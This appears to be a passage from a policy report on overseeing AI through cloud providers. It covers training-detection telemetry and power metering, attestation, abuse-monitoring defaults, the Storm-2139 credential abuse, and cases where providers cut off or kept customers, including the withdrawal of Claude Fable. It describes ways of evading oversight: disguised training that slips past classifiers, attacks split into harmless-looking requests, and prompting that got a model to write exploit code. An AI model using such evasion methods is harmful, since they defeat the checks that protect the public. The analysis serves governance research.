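Bills are particularly useful for ruling customers out. A thousand H100s running for 90 days at full speed, which no real job achieves, would do less than 8% of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The provider can ignore that customer without knowing anything about its work, unless the customer is also renting elsewhere. To catch runs split among providers, Heim and colleagues suggest also checking the rate of computation. The provider would then notice a customer with enough chips for a reportable run before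 the customer's total reached the threshold.

The bill for OpenAI or Anthropic always shows more than enough computing power, so the provider has to find out how the developer divided it among its jobs. Network records help a little, because two servers with no connection between them can't have worked closely on the same run. Beyond that, the provider needs workload classification or the developer's cooperation.

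A cooperative developer could use compute accounting to prove that it hadn't trained a model above some compute threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the developer might account for every job in its data centres, show that none contributed to such a run, and show that the jobs together used the chips' full capacity, leaving none for a hidden run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes building the necessary meters into the chips. Anthropic would need records from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no single provider could prove this on its behalf.

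### Newer research on recognising training

Several studies from 2026 test the distinction that the MIT data left out. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine basic readings that Nvidia chips can supply once a second without slowing down, whereas more detailed profiling tools can make a job take over ten times as long. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data centre model. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs.

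In the example of 10,000 jobs, however, these rates would produce about 306 false flags and 10 correct ones, so only about 3% of the flags would be right. A provider would need an extraordinarily accurate classifier to do without the size filter.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training jobs and then retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier's accuracy averaged above 90% on types of disguise missing from its training data, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. Their largest jobs ran on eight chips. The method needs trustworthy readings from the chips, which a provider may not have if the customer rents bare metal.

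A power meter outside the customer's control avoids that problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre and looked for the regular power fluctuations that training produces. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a data centre doing no training would set off nearly three false alarms a day.

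Disguised training is much easier to detect when it is watched for longer. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, they caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. If a provider could match those rates across its 10,000 jobs, it would get about 10 false flags and 9 or 10 correct ones.

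In small-scale tests, disguise also meant that a model needed 93–267% more computing power to reach the same quality. Heim and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that the loss of efficiency might deter many customers, since a frontier run is already so expensive. But the data centre in the newer study is a mathematical model, and Kimpson and colleagues note that other equipment with a similar cycle can cause false alarms.

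In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a different approach on real hardware. The customer declares what it will run, the verifier records the current that this work draws, and a monitor then flags any current that looks different. The verifier doesn't need examples of forbidden work. With a sensor on the supply to a single H200 chip, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of hidden training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

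At that rate, a 38,000-chip cluster with one sensor per chip would set off about 4,300 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine the readings before acting on them. The method also depends heavily on the original recordings. If they leave out some of the declared work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, which the verifier will notice. But if the customer has corrupted the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble.

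A longer-term difficulty is that training and inference are becoming more alike. Developers now often improve a model by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing the successful attempts, and generating those attempts is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may make the two harder for classifiers to separate. The distinction may also matter less. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, sometimes with as much computation as a small training run. A provider that looked only for training would miss these improvements.

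### Proving facts about a job without revealing it

A cloud provider cannot tell from power use whether a customer is training a model on novels or on virus genomes. Confidential computing might let the customer prove which data it used, although it also hides more of the customer's work from the provider.

On an ordinary rented server, the provider's management software can technically read anything in memory. With confidential computing, the hardware encrypts the memory and the provider never has the keys. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a system that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia chips and also encrypts the links between them. It hides the model's weights, the prompts and the answers, which makes it attractive as a defence against theft. Some detailed profiling tools are disabled in this mode so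 that they can't leak the protected data. The provider still knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long. Asad and Grunseid found little or no change in power use, so monitoring methods based on power may still work.

The proof comes from a procedure called attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of what it ran. Suppose a provider wants to know what share of a training dataset consists of biological sequences. It could work as follows:

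1. The customer and the provider agree on a program that counts biological sequences and outputs only their share of the data.
2. The customer starts the program on a protected machine. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single line.
3. The program reads the dataset and produces the share, along with a fingerprint of the dataset.
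4. The processor signs all of this with a key that the customer can't reach, and the AI chip signs a statement that it is genuine and in protected mode.
5. The provider checks the signatures against information from the chip makers, and checks that the software's fingerprint is that of the agreed program.
6. The customer gets a second signed record for the training run. If it has the same dataset fingerprint, the provider knows that the customer trained on the data it counted.

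*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can produce records like these for dataset statistics, training, fine-tuning, evaluations and chat sessions. Training datasets are often too big for protected memory, and training software reads them from outside it in random order. The system therefore uses a fingerprint that is the same whatever order the data is read in. On an Intel processor and an H100, it added less than 11% overhead to common operations.

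They assume that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, for example by tapping the connections to its memory. This assumption is fairly safe when a cloud customer is proving something to its provider, because the machines are in the provider's building. It is much less safe when Meta or SpaceX is proving something to a regulator about its own data centre.

The proof shows that the agreed program ran, but the program might miss sequences the customer had disguised. The proof also covers only the jobs the customer submits, so the customer would need compute accounting as well to show that there were no other jobs.

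The same technique could link a model to its history or its test results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates showing that a model came from particular code and data, or that text came from a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety tests, so an auditor can verify a model's results while the developer keeps the model secret. Both uses still require everyone to trust the hardware maker.

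A mathematical proof of training could remove the need for that trust. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one for language models, which would let a developer prove facts about training without revealing the model. The researchers estimated the computing time for full-sized models by adding up the times of individual operations, measured on one older Nvidia chip with artificial data. Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that earlier proofs of this type were less efficient and harder to scale than protected hardware.

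### How close this is to practical use

Some cloud customers can already check which model is answering them. Microsoft's Azure has offered a service that runs a language model on a protected machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that the service publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Anyone can compare the machine's signed record with this list.

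Asad and Grunseid, of the vendor Confidential.ai, found that inference slowed by only about 1–3% when they had configured the software well, but by 30–40% with standard settings. Training on eight chips was 10–13% slower, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data, all of which the hardware has to encrypt. That would add ten days or more to a 90-day training run. The slowdown for a frontier model would probably be greater, since they tested a single server and didn't measure traffic between servers.

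Scale is a bigger obstacle than speed. On the systems covered by Nvidia's documentation for confidential containers, all the AI chips in a server must belong to the same protected machine. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a full rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), Nvidia still listed attesting dozens of chips as a single trusted system among the challenges. A training run on 38,000 chips would fill more than 500 of these racks.

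Attestation, unlike power metering, needs the customer's cooperation, because the customer has to run the agreed software and accept the slowdown. If Amazon or Google wanted attestation proofs from developers, it would have to require them in the rental contract.

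## Safeguards and terms in the model services that clouds sell

In a model service, unlike a chip rental, the cloud company can usually see what its customers ask the model. It could block a request, keep a copy, have an employee read the copy, or close the account. How much of this happens in Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform depends on the model, the customer's contract and, increasingly, what the model's developer demands.

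### One request, from sign-up to suspension

Suppose a software company wants to use Claude through Bedrock to answer pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. The company needs an AWS account with a valid payment method. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that customers no longer have to activate each model by hand. Anthropic still asks new customers to fill in a form about their intended use, although AWS exempts those who reach Claude through one of Bedrock's two main technical interfaces. An ordinary customer can probably start using a capable model without anyone at AWS reviewing the application.

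The company also has to follow both AWS's and Anthropic's acceptable use policies. In advice to public-sector customers, AWS describes three layers of protection: the safeguards built into the model, the developer's policy, and Bedrock's own abuse detection. AWS warns that these layers can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need. For example, a police analyst who pastes in a death threat may look much like the person who wrote it.

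When a pharmacist asks which common painkillers are most dangerous in combination, a filter may check the question before the model receives it, the model may refuse, and another filter may check the answer on its way back. If a filter blocks the exchange, the customer's program gets an error or an empty answer.

Abuse monitoring is slower and looks for patterns across many requests. Microsoft's system, the most fully described, scores each customer on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it seems deliberate, as when a customer repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards. One question from a pharmacist would hardly affect the score.

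In *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (2021), Javadi, Norval and colleagues argued that companies selling AI over the internet should check for "misuse indicators", patterns of use that justify a closer look. For example, a customer who sends a huge number of different faces to a facial recognition service may be running a surveillance system, or may just be sorting a newspaper's photo archive. The pattern gives the provider a reason to question the customer but doesn't prove wrongdoing.

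At Microsoft, another AI model usually checks a sample of the flagged requests first. Employees review requests when the automated check is inconclusive or unavailable. They can open only specific requests, and only with a manager's approval. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can normally explain or fix the problem before losing access. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to immediate suspension.

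AWS and Google also contact customers before most suspensions. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. AWS emails the address on the account, so the pharmacy software company could lose access to Claude if nobody reads that inbox.

### Which safeguards are on by default

The three companies have quite different defaults. The table covers their usual terms in 2026, but not the stricter terms for the most capable models.

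| | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Gemini models on Google's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filters | Off until the customer sets them up | On, with thresholds at medium severity | Off since Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Who can turn them off | The customer | The customer, if Microsoft approves | The customer |
| What the company may keep for abuse monitoring | Nothing for many models; flagged requests and answers for most OpenAI models, up to 30 days | A sample of flagged requests and answers, for human review | Flagged requests, up to 90 days |
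| Who can avoid this storage | Eligible customers | Approved customers | Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement |

Microsoft is the strictest about filters. Any customer can adjust the thresholds, but Microsoft must approve turning a filter off, and it accepts requests only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. This rule covers the models that Microsoft sells itself, including OpenAI's. Microsoft says customers can turn the filter off without approval for some other models in its catalogue.

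Google lets customers choose which safety filters to use, with a few exceptions. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists two filters that nobody can turn off, for child sexual abuse material and for sensitive personal information. Google also runs its own filter for child abuse images on the Claude models it hosts, separate from Anthropic's filters. Bedrock also checks images for child sexual abuse material, and AWS may report what it finds to the authorities.

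These filters would do little to stop the misuse that most worries people who study frontier AI. Microsoft rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and checks for attempts to bypass safeguards and for copied material. It has no default category specifically for hacking or biological weapons. Google has a "dangerous content" category, but it is off unless the customer turns it on. The main obstacles for someone seeking help with a pathogen would be the model's own training and any filters that the developer supplied.

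The exemptions from monitoring go mainly to large customers. Google Cloud doesn't log the prompts of customers with a Master Agreement when they use ordinary Gemini models. In August 2026, it still offered other customers a form to request the same exemption, but its November rules no longer mention a form. Microsoft's condition about account teams also largely limits its exemption to large customers.

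This makes some sense, because a cloud company knows its biggest customers well and can hold them to a contract. But a bank with 50,000 employees also has many passwords and access keys that it could lose.

### Storm-2139

The best-known case of abuse on a cloud company's model service involved stolen credentials. In July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using paying customers' credentials for the Azure OpenAI service to generate content that broke its rules. It traced this to a network it calls Storm-2139. Members had collected credentials that customers had left exposed online, altered what the service would do, and sold access to others. The buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

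Microsoft sorted the people involved into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users. It cut off the stolen access and added safeguards. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia under laws on computer fraud, copyright and racketeering. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation, and the seizure gave its investigators more evidence. Afterwards, some members blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

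In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The unit had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

Storm-2139 used accounts that belonged to genuine customers, so a stricter sign-up process would not have stopped it. Microsoft had to notice that the accounts were being misused, which is harder if the victim is exempt from monitoring. Microsoft tells customers that detection may be less accurate without human review.

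The case also shows what a large cloud company can do after it detects abuse. Microsoft has a standing unit of investigators and lawyers for this kind of work, which few AI developers could match. But the account comes from Microsoft, and detecting one network is little evidence of how many others it missed.

### Who watches when the model belongs to someone else

When a cloud company sells another developer's model, either firm could look for misuse.

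Traditionally, the cloud company was responsible for detecting misuse of the models it hosted. On Bedrock, AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that, according to AWS, the developer can't enter. As of April 2026, AWS stored no prompts or answers, allowed no human review, and shared at most anonymised statistics with developers. Microsoft similarly promises customers that OpenAI can't access their requests to the OpenAI models it hosts. If OpenAI banned a hacker from ChatGPT, it would have no direct way of noticing the same person using its models on Azure.

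Customers who use Claude on Microsoft Foundry sign in and pay through Azure, but Microsoft says that Anthropic, rather than Microsoft, operates the model and is the data processor, the firm that handles the customer's data under privacy law. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some Claude models can run on Azure machines, where Anthropic also stores any content that its safety systems flag for review. The rest run on Anthropic's own infrastructure.

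Some customers dislike this arrangement. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who works with a large Dutch bank and says the bank doesn't allow Claude through Foundry. At the time, flagged content could leave Azure for Anthropic's reviewers, and customers couldn't restrict processing to Europe. This is one anonymous comment, but it fits what other regulated companies have told Anthropic.

Neither arrangement lets any one company see all of a user's requests. A person could split a project by using Claude through Bedrock, through Google and directly from Anthropic. AWS would see only the Bedrock requests, and Anthropic might see everything except those.

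Promises of zero data retention, under which nobody stores the prompts or answers, limit how both the developer and the cloud company can monitor for misuse. Filters still work because they check each request as it arrives. A company can also detect some patterns by counting how many of a customer's requests its classifiers flagged, without keeping the text.

Suppose a hacker splits an attack into 200 programming questions that each look harmless, and the filters flag none of them. Someone would have to read the questions together to see the attack, but with zero retention the questions aren't stored. That also means nobody can recheck them later with a better detector.

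### Stricter terms for the most capable models

Anthropic used this argument in 2026 to change the rules on every cloud. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so detecting it requires storing data for a while. It adds that thefts of business customers' credentials, as in the Storm-2139 case, are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

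Anthropic designates its strongest models as "Covered Models". As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safety filters. By default, all prompts and answers must be kept for at least 30 days, wherever the customer buys the model.

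The three clouds meet this requirement in different ways. The table shows the arrangements for Claude Fable 5 in late 2026.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | AWS | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | Google |
| Who monitors stored requests | AWS | Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
| Does Anthropic receive them? | No | Yes | Yes; the customer must turn on sharing |

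Amazon's arrangement was different at first. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS (2026) told customers to turn on a setting that let it share their data with Anthropic, which required 30-day storage and human review. InfoQ (2026) noted that some teams had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed there. AWS withdrew the model after three days, at Anthropic's request, following a US export-control directive.

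By October, AWS no longer shared this data with developers. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS now carries out the review that the developer requires, and that requests to Fable fail unless the customer has agreed to it. Customers who want an exemption must ask Anthropic, which decides who is eligible. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 still work with nothing stored.

The 30-day rule was a problem even for Microsoft, which both sells and uses Fable. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of the model over concerns about how long sensitive company data would remain available for review.

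Anthropic then worked with more than 100 companies, including every American bank that regulators consider globally important, on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can keep the stored requests in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with nothing stored. On Bedrock, that exemption ends on December 31, 2026.

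The compromise should work well when a bank's employee misuses the model or a thief steals the bank's keys, because the bank wants to know, but it would work badly if the customer were the culprit, since the warning would go to the people responsible. Anthropic guards against this mainly by choosing which customers are eligible. Real-time filters also still apply to everyone, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

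Google has its own category, "Advanced AI", for other developers' strongest models. It covers all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Customers must accept a safety addendum before using these models, and Google keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. The developer also controls exemptions from storage here. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* states that OpenAI must approve each exemption request for its flagship models, even if the customer already has an exemption when buying directly from OpenAI.

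Google applies less strict rules to its own models. Its equivalent category, "Google Frontier Models", contains only a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and answers for that model, but it stores them in the customer's environment, and its employees don't review them if the customer has a Master Agreement. Under the ordinary rules for other Gemini models, Google doesn't log such a customer's prompts at all. This is roughly the conflict of interest that Heim and colleagues warned about in 2024, though Google could reply that the rules for Claude and GPT partly reflect what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for.

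In 2026 Anthropic imposed conditions on the cloud companies, whereas the case for overseeing AI through these companies assumes that they will impose safety conditions on developers. AWS tells customers that it reviews their requests only where a developer requires it. The cloud companies still influenced who holds the data and who reads it, and Amazon's customers got more privacy from Anthropic than Google's or Microsoft's customers did.

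### Choosing which models to offer

A cloud company also influences AI use by deciding which models to list. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Gorwa and Veale studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, which host models uploaded by their users, handle harmful models. They consider this one of the hardest problems in moderating online platforms, because a model can contain objectionable material and is also a tool with many uses. A moderator can't tell from a model's weights what people will do with it.

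Hugging Face hosts too many models to test each one thoroughly. Cloud companies run a much smaller number as managed services and can examine them before offering them to customers. Microsoft scans prominent models for malware, security holes and hidden backdoors before listing them. These checks protect customers from compromised models, but don't show whether a model will help someone build a bomb.

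DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was an early test of which models cloud companies would offer. DeepSeek published the weights on January 20, 2025. Microsoft listed R1 nine days later, and Amazon the day after that. Microsoft announced that the model had passed safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but didn't announce what result would have led it to reject R1.

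That same week, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had improperly extracted large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, but Microsoft still listed R1.

Hosting R1 on Azure solved one problem with DeepSeek's own app, which sent users' data to servers in China. On Azure, the data went to Microsoft instead. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that the company barred its employees from using the app because of where the data went and the risk of Chinese propaganda in the answers. Smith also said that Microsoft had altered the model it hosted to remove "harmful side effects", but he didn't specify what they were.

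Hosting alone didn't fix R1's weak safeguards. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version in September 2025 using a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The host's filters matter more when a model seldom refuses, but on Bedrock, Amazon only recommended adding filters to R1 and left the decision to the customer.

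Chinese models have since become a normal part of the catalogues. In September 2025 Amazon added a newer DeepSeek model and several of Alibaba's Qwen models to Bedrock, and in December it added models from Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Google also began hosting DeepSeek and Qwen models that year.

A cloud company can reasonably argue that listing these models in its model service gives it a better chance of noticing misuse, since customers could otherwise run them on rented chips.

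The argument is weaker for customers who would never have gone to that trouble. A listing gives them access to a model in minutes, through an account their employer has already approved.

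## Refusing or withdrawing service

A provider has leverage over a customer if it can impose a cost that the customer can't cheaply avoid. AWS has almost none over a small business that could move its website to another host in an afternoon. It has a great deal over a developer that would need a year to replace its chips, provided that AWS really could and would cut the developer off. That depends on four tests:

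- Legal right: the contract or the law lets the provider stop serving the customer.
- Technical ability: the provider can turn off the thing it objects to.
- Knowledge: the provider can find out that the customer has broken a rule.
- Willingness: the provider will accept losing the business.

A provider that fails any of these has little leverage, even if it only wants to threaten, because a customer who suspects a bluff can ignore the threat.

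### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on AWS and had about 15 million accounts. According to *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Amazon told Parler several times that its users' posts broke the AWS acceptable use policy. Parler didn't deny this, but said it was working on the problem. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, AWS stopped hosting Parler.

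Parler sued, alleging that Amazon had acted for political reasons and to favour Twitter. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to make Amazon take Parler back while the case continued. In her order, quoted in *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*, she rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured requiring AWS to host "the kind of abusive, violent content at issue".

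Amazon seems to have had the legal right to close Parler's account, since the court declined to intervene. Closing an account is technically easy, and Amazon could find the breaches by reading posts on the site. All of this was already true when Amazon sent its warnings, but the riot made Amazon willing to act. Losing Parler can't have cost AWS much.

The cut-off hurt Parler badly for a while. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* that two weeks after the riot, Parler still depended on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones web page. According to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*, Parler had said publicly that it would be back by the end of January but also complained that Amazon's rejection had deterred other hosts.

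A frontier developer such as Anthropic would have the opposite problem. Other suppliers would probably be glad to serve it, as SpaceX was, but few have enough chips to spare.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Parler's posts were easy to read, but a cloud company usually can't see what its customers store. On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that its standard terms forbid such use and that it was hiring the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate with help from technical consultants.

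Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the reviewers had read Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had not opened the Israeli defence ministry's files. They found evidence about how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and about its use of AI services. On September 25, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

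Some news reports went further than Smith did. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek said the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith wrote only that Microsoft had found evidence that "supports elements of" *The Guardian*'s reporting. A storage bill can show that a customer keeps an enormous amount of data, but not that the data consists of phone calls. That claim came from *The Guardian*'s sources, and Smith acknowledged that they had information Microsoft couldn't access without breaking its privacy promises.

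So Microsoft knew enough to act only because journalists helped. It would probably need similar help with an AI developer that rents its chips. Microsoft's records might show a very large computing job, but someone inside the developer would have to reveal that it had skipped a safety test it had promised to run.

Microsoft also faced pressure from its own staff. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* describes protests at Microsoft events, after which the company fired five employees. Microsoft limited its commercial loss by ending only certain services and continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel. The military unit may not have lost much either, since seven weeks is long enough to copy a lot of data to another provider.

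The decision did not immediately become a norm among cloud companies. The digital rights group EFF had also asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their human rights promises. It reported that Google gave no substantive answer and that Amazon did not acknowledge the request.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the three clouds

In early 2026 the American military tried to use its importance as a customer to make cloud companies stop doing business with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as TechInformed reported.

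Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, told Bloomberg Government that Hegseth's policy would effectively stop Anthropic from working with partners such as Amazon. Taken literally, the policy would have deprived Anthropic of most of the machines it used.

The formal notice in early March was much narrower. It labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category that the law reserves for threats from adversaries. But according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, it covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Google and Amazon soon announced the same conclusion.

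Claude therefore stayed on all three clouds. AWS offered to help customers move their Defense Department work to other models on AWS, according to Digital Today, so it stood to keep the revenue from that work as well as its revenue from Anthropic.

Microsoft went further and took Anthropic's side in court. In a brief dated March 10, Microsoft (2026) asked a federal judge in San Francisco to temporarily suspend the designation for existing contracts. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but gave contractors no time. Microsoft argued that contractors would have to find every product that contained Claude, then rebuild it or buy a replacement. It also agreed with Anthropic that AI shouldn't conduct domestic mass surveillance, and it opposed letting machines start a war on their own.

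Most of the brief, though, is about costs to contractors, and it is good evidence of how much Microsoft had come to depend on Anthropic. Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the military.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, which rest on different laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin struck down one in August and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Lin also blocked Hegseth's order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full appeals court will probably rehear the case.

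The cloud companies know which of their customers are military. They were able to withdraw Claude from military work in their model services, but Microsoft's brief suggests that removing it from finished products would have been slow. None of them was willing to give up Anthropic altogether. They adopted a reading of the law that let them keep working with both the Pentagon and Anthropic, and the Pentagon's notice left room for that reading.

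### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Three months later, Amazon helped trigger a government order against Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Hellard reports in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* that Amazon told Anthropic first.

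*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then raised the matter with senior government officials on Thursday, June 11. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative, because an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening or the next morning.

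On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable or Mythos, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

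The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Amodei had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

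The government's legal authority was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests the department may have lacked that power. Anthropic still complied the same evening, and one of its customers sued.

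The letter went to Anthropic, and the cloud companies acted on what Anthropic told them. At 9:26 p.m., AWS posted a notice that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions (Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). Microsoft's GitHub suspended Fable in its coding assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026). Both companies kept Anthropic's other models running. Microsoft promoted Claude on Foundry later that month, while Fable was still unavailable (Virtualization Review, 2026).

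The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Fable returned on July 1, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that it was available on Bedrock that day.

Amazon came close to passing all four tests. Its terms presumably allowed it to stop offering Fable on its own service, and it showed on Friday night that it could do so quickly. It knew about the problem because its researchers had found it. But it kept selling Fable until Anthropic asked it to stop.

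One likely reason is that removing Fable from Bedrock would have lost Amazon sales without making the model much harder to get, since customers could have bought it from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. The government could stop sales everywhere at once. Amazon may also have thought such a decision belonged to the government. The company's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

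Amazon's report still had far more effect than most contract terms could have. But a company that calls the government doesn't control what happens next. Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic and lost sales of Fable for almost three weeks.

Microsoft's Brad Smith thought Washington was right to act on the concern about Fable but had used the wrong tool, according to Stan's *Brad Smith* (2026). Smith complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". Microsoft has also asked for a law requiring cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

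### Who can afford to lose whom

No cloud company in these four cases refused, on safety grounds, to serve a frontier developer. Amazon came closest with its report on Fable, but it left it to the government to refuse. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable because of data retention, and The Free Press Journal reports that it kept offering the model to customers.

Private pressure is harder to rule out. If a provider demanded better security before signing a contract with a developer, neither company would have much reason to announce it.

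Money is probably a large part of the explanation. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. That is about 6% of the roughly $175 billion a year AWS takes in from cloud infrastructure at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The same calculation for Google gives roughly $16.5 billion out of $108 billion, or 15%. The real shares will differ, because Anthropic can spend more than the minimum and won't spread its payments evenly. But few companies would give up 15% of a division's revenue over a disagreement about security, and Google would also be damaging its own investment in Anthropic.

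Anthropic has as much to fear from a split as Amazon does, because it couldn't quickly replace Amazon's chips. When two companies can hurt each other this badly, they are more likely to negotiate than to carry out threats.

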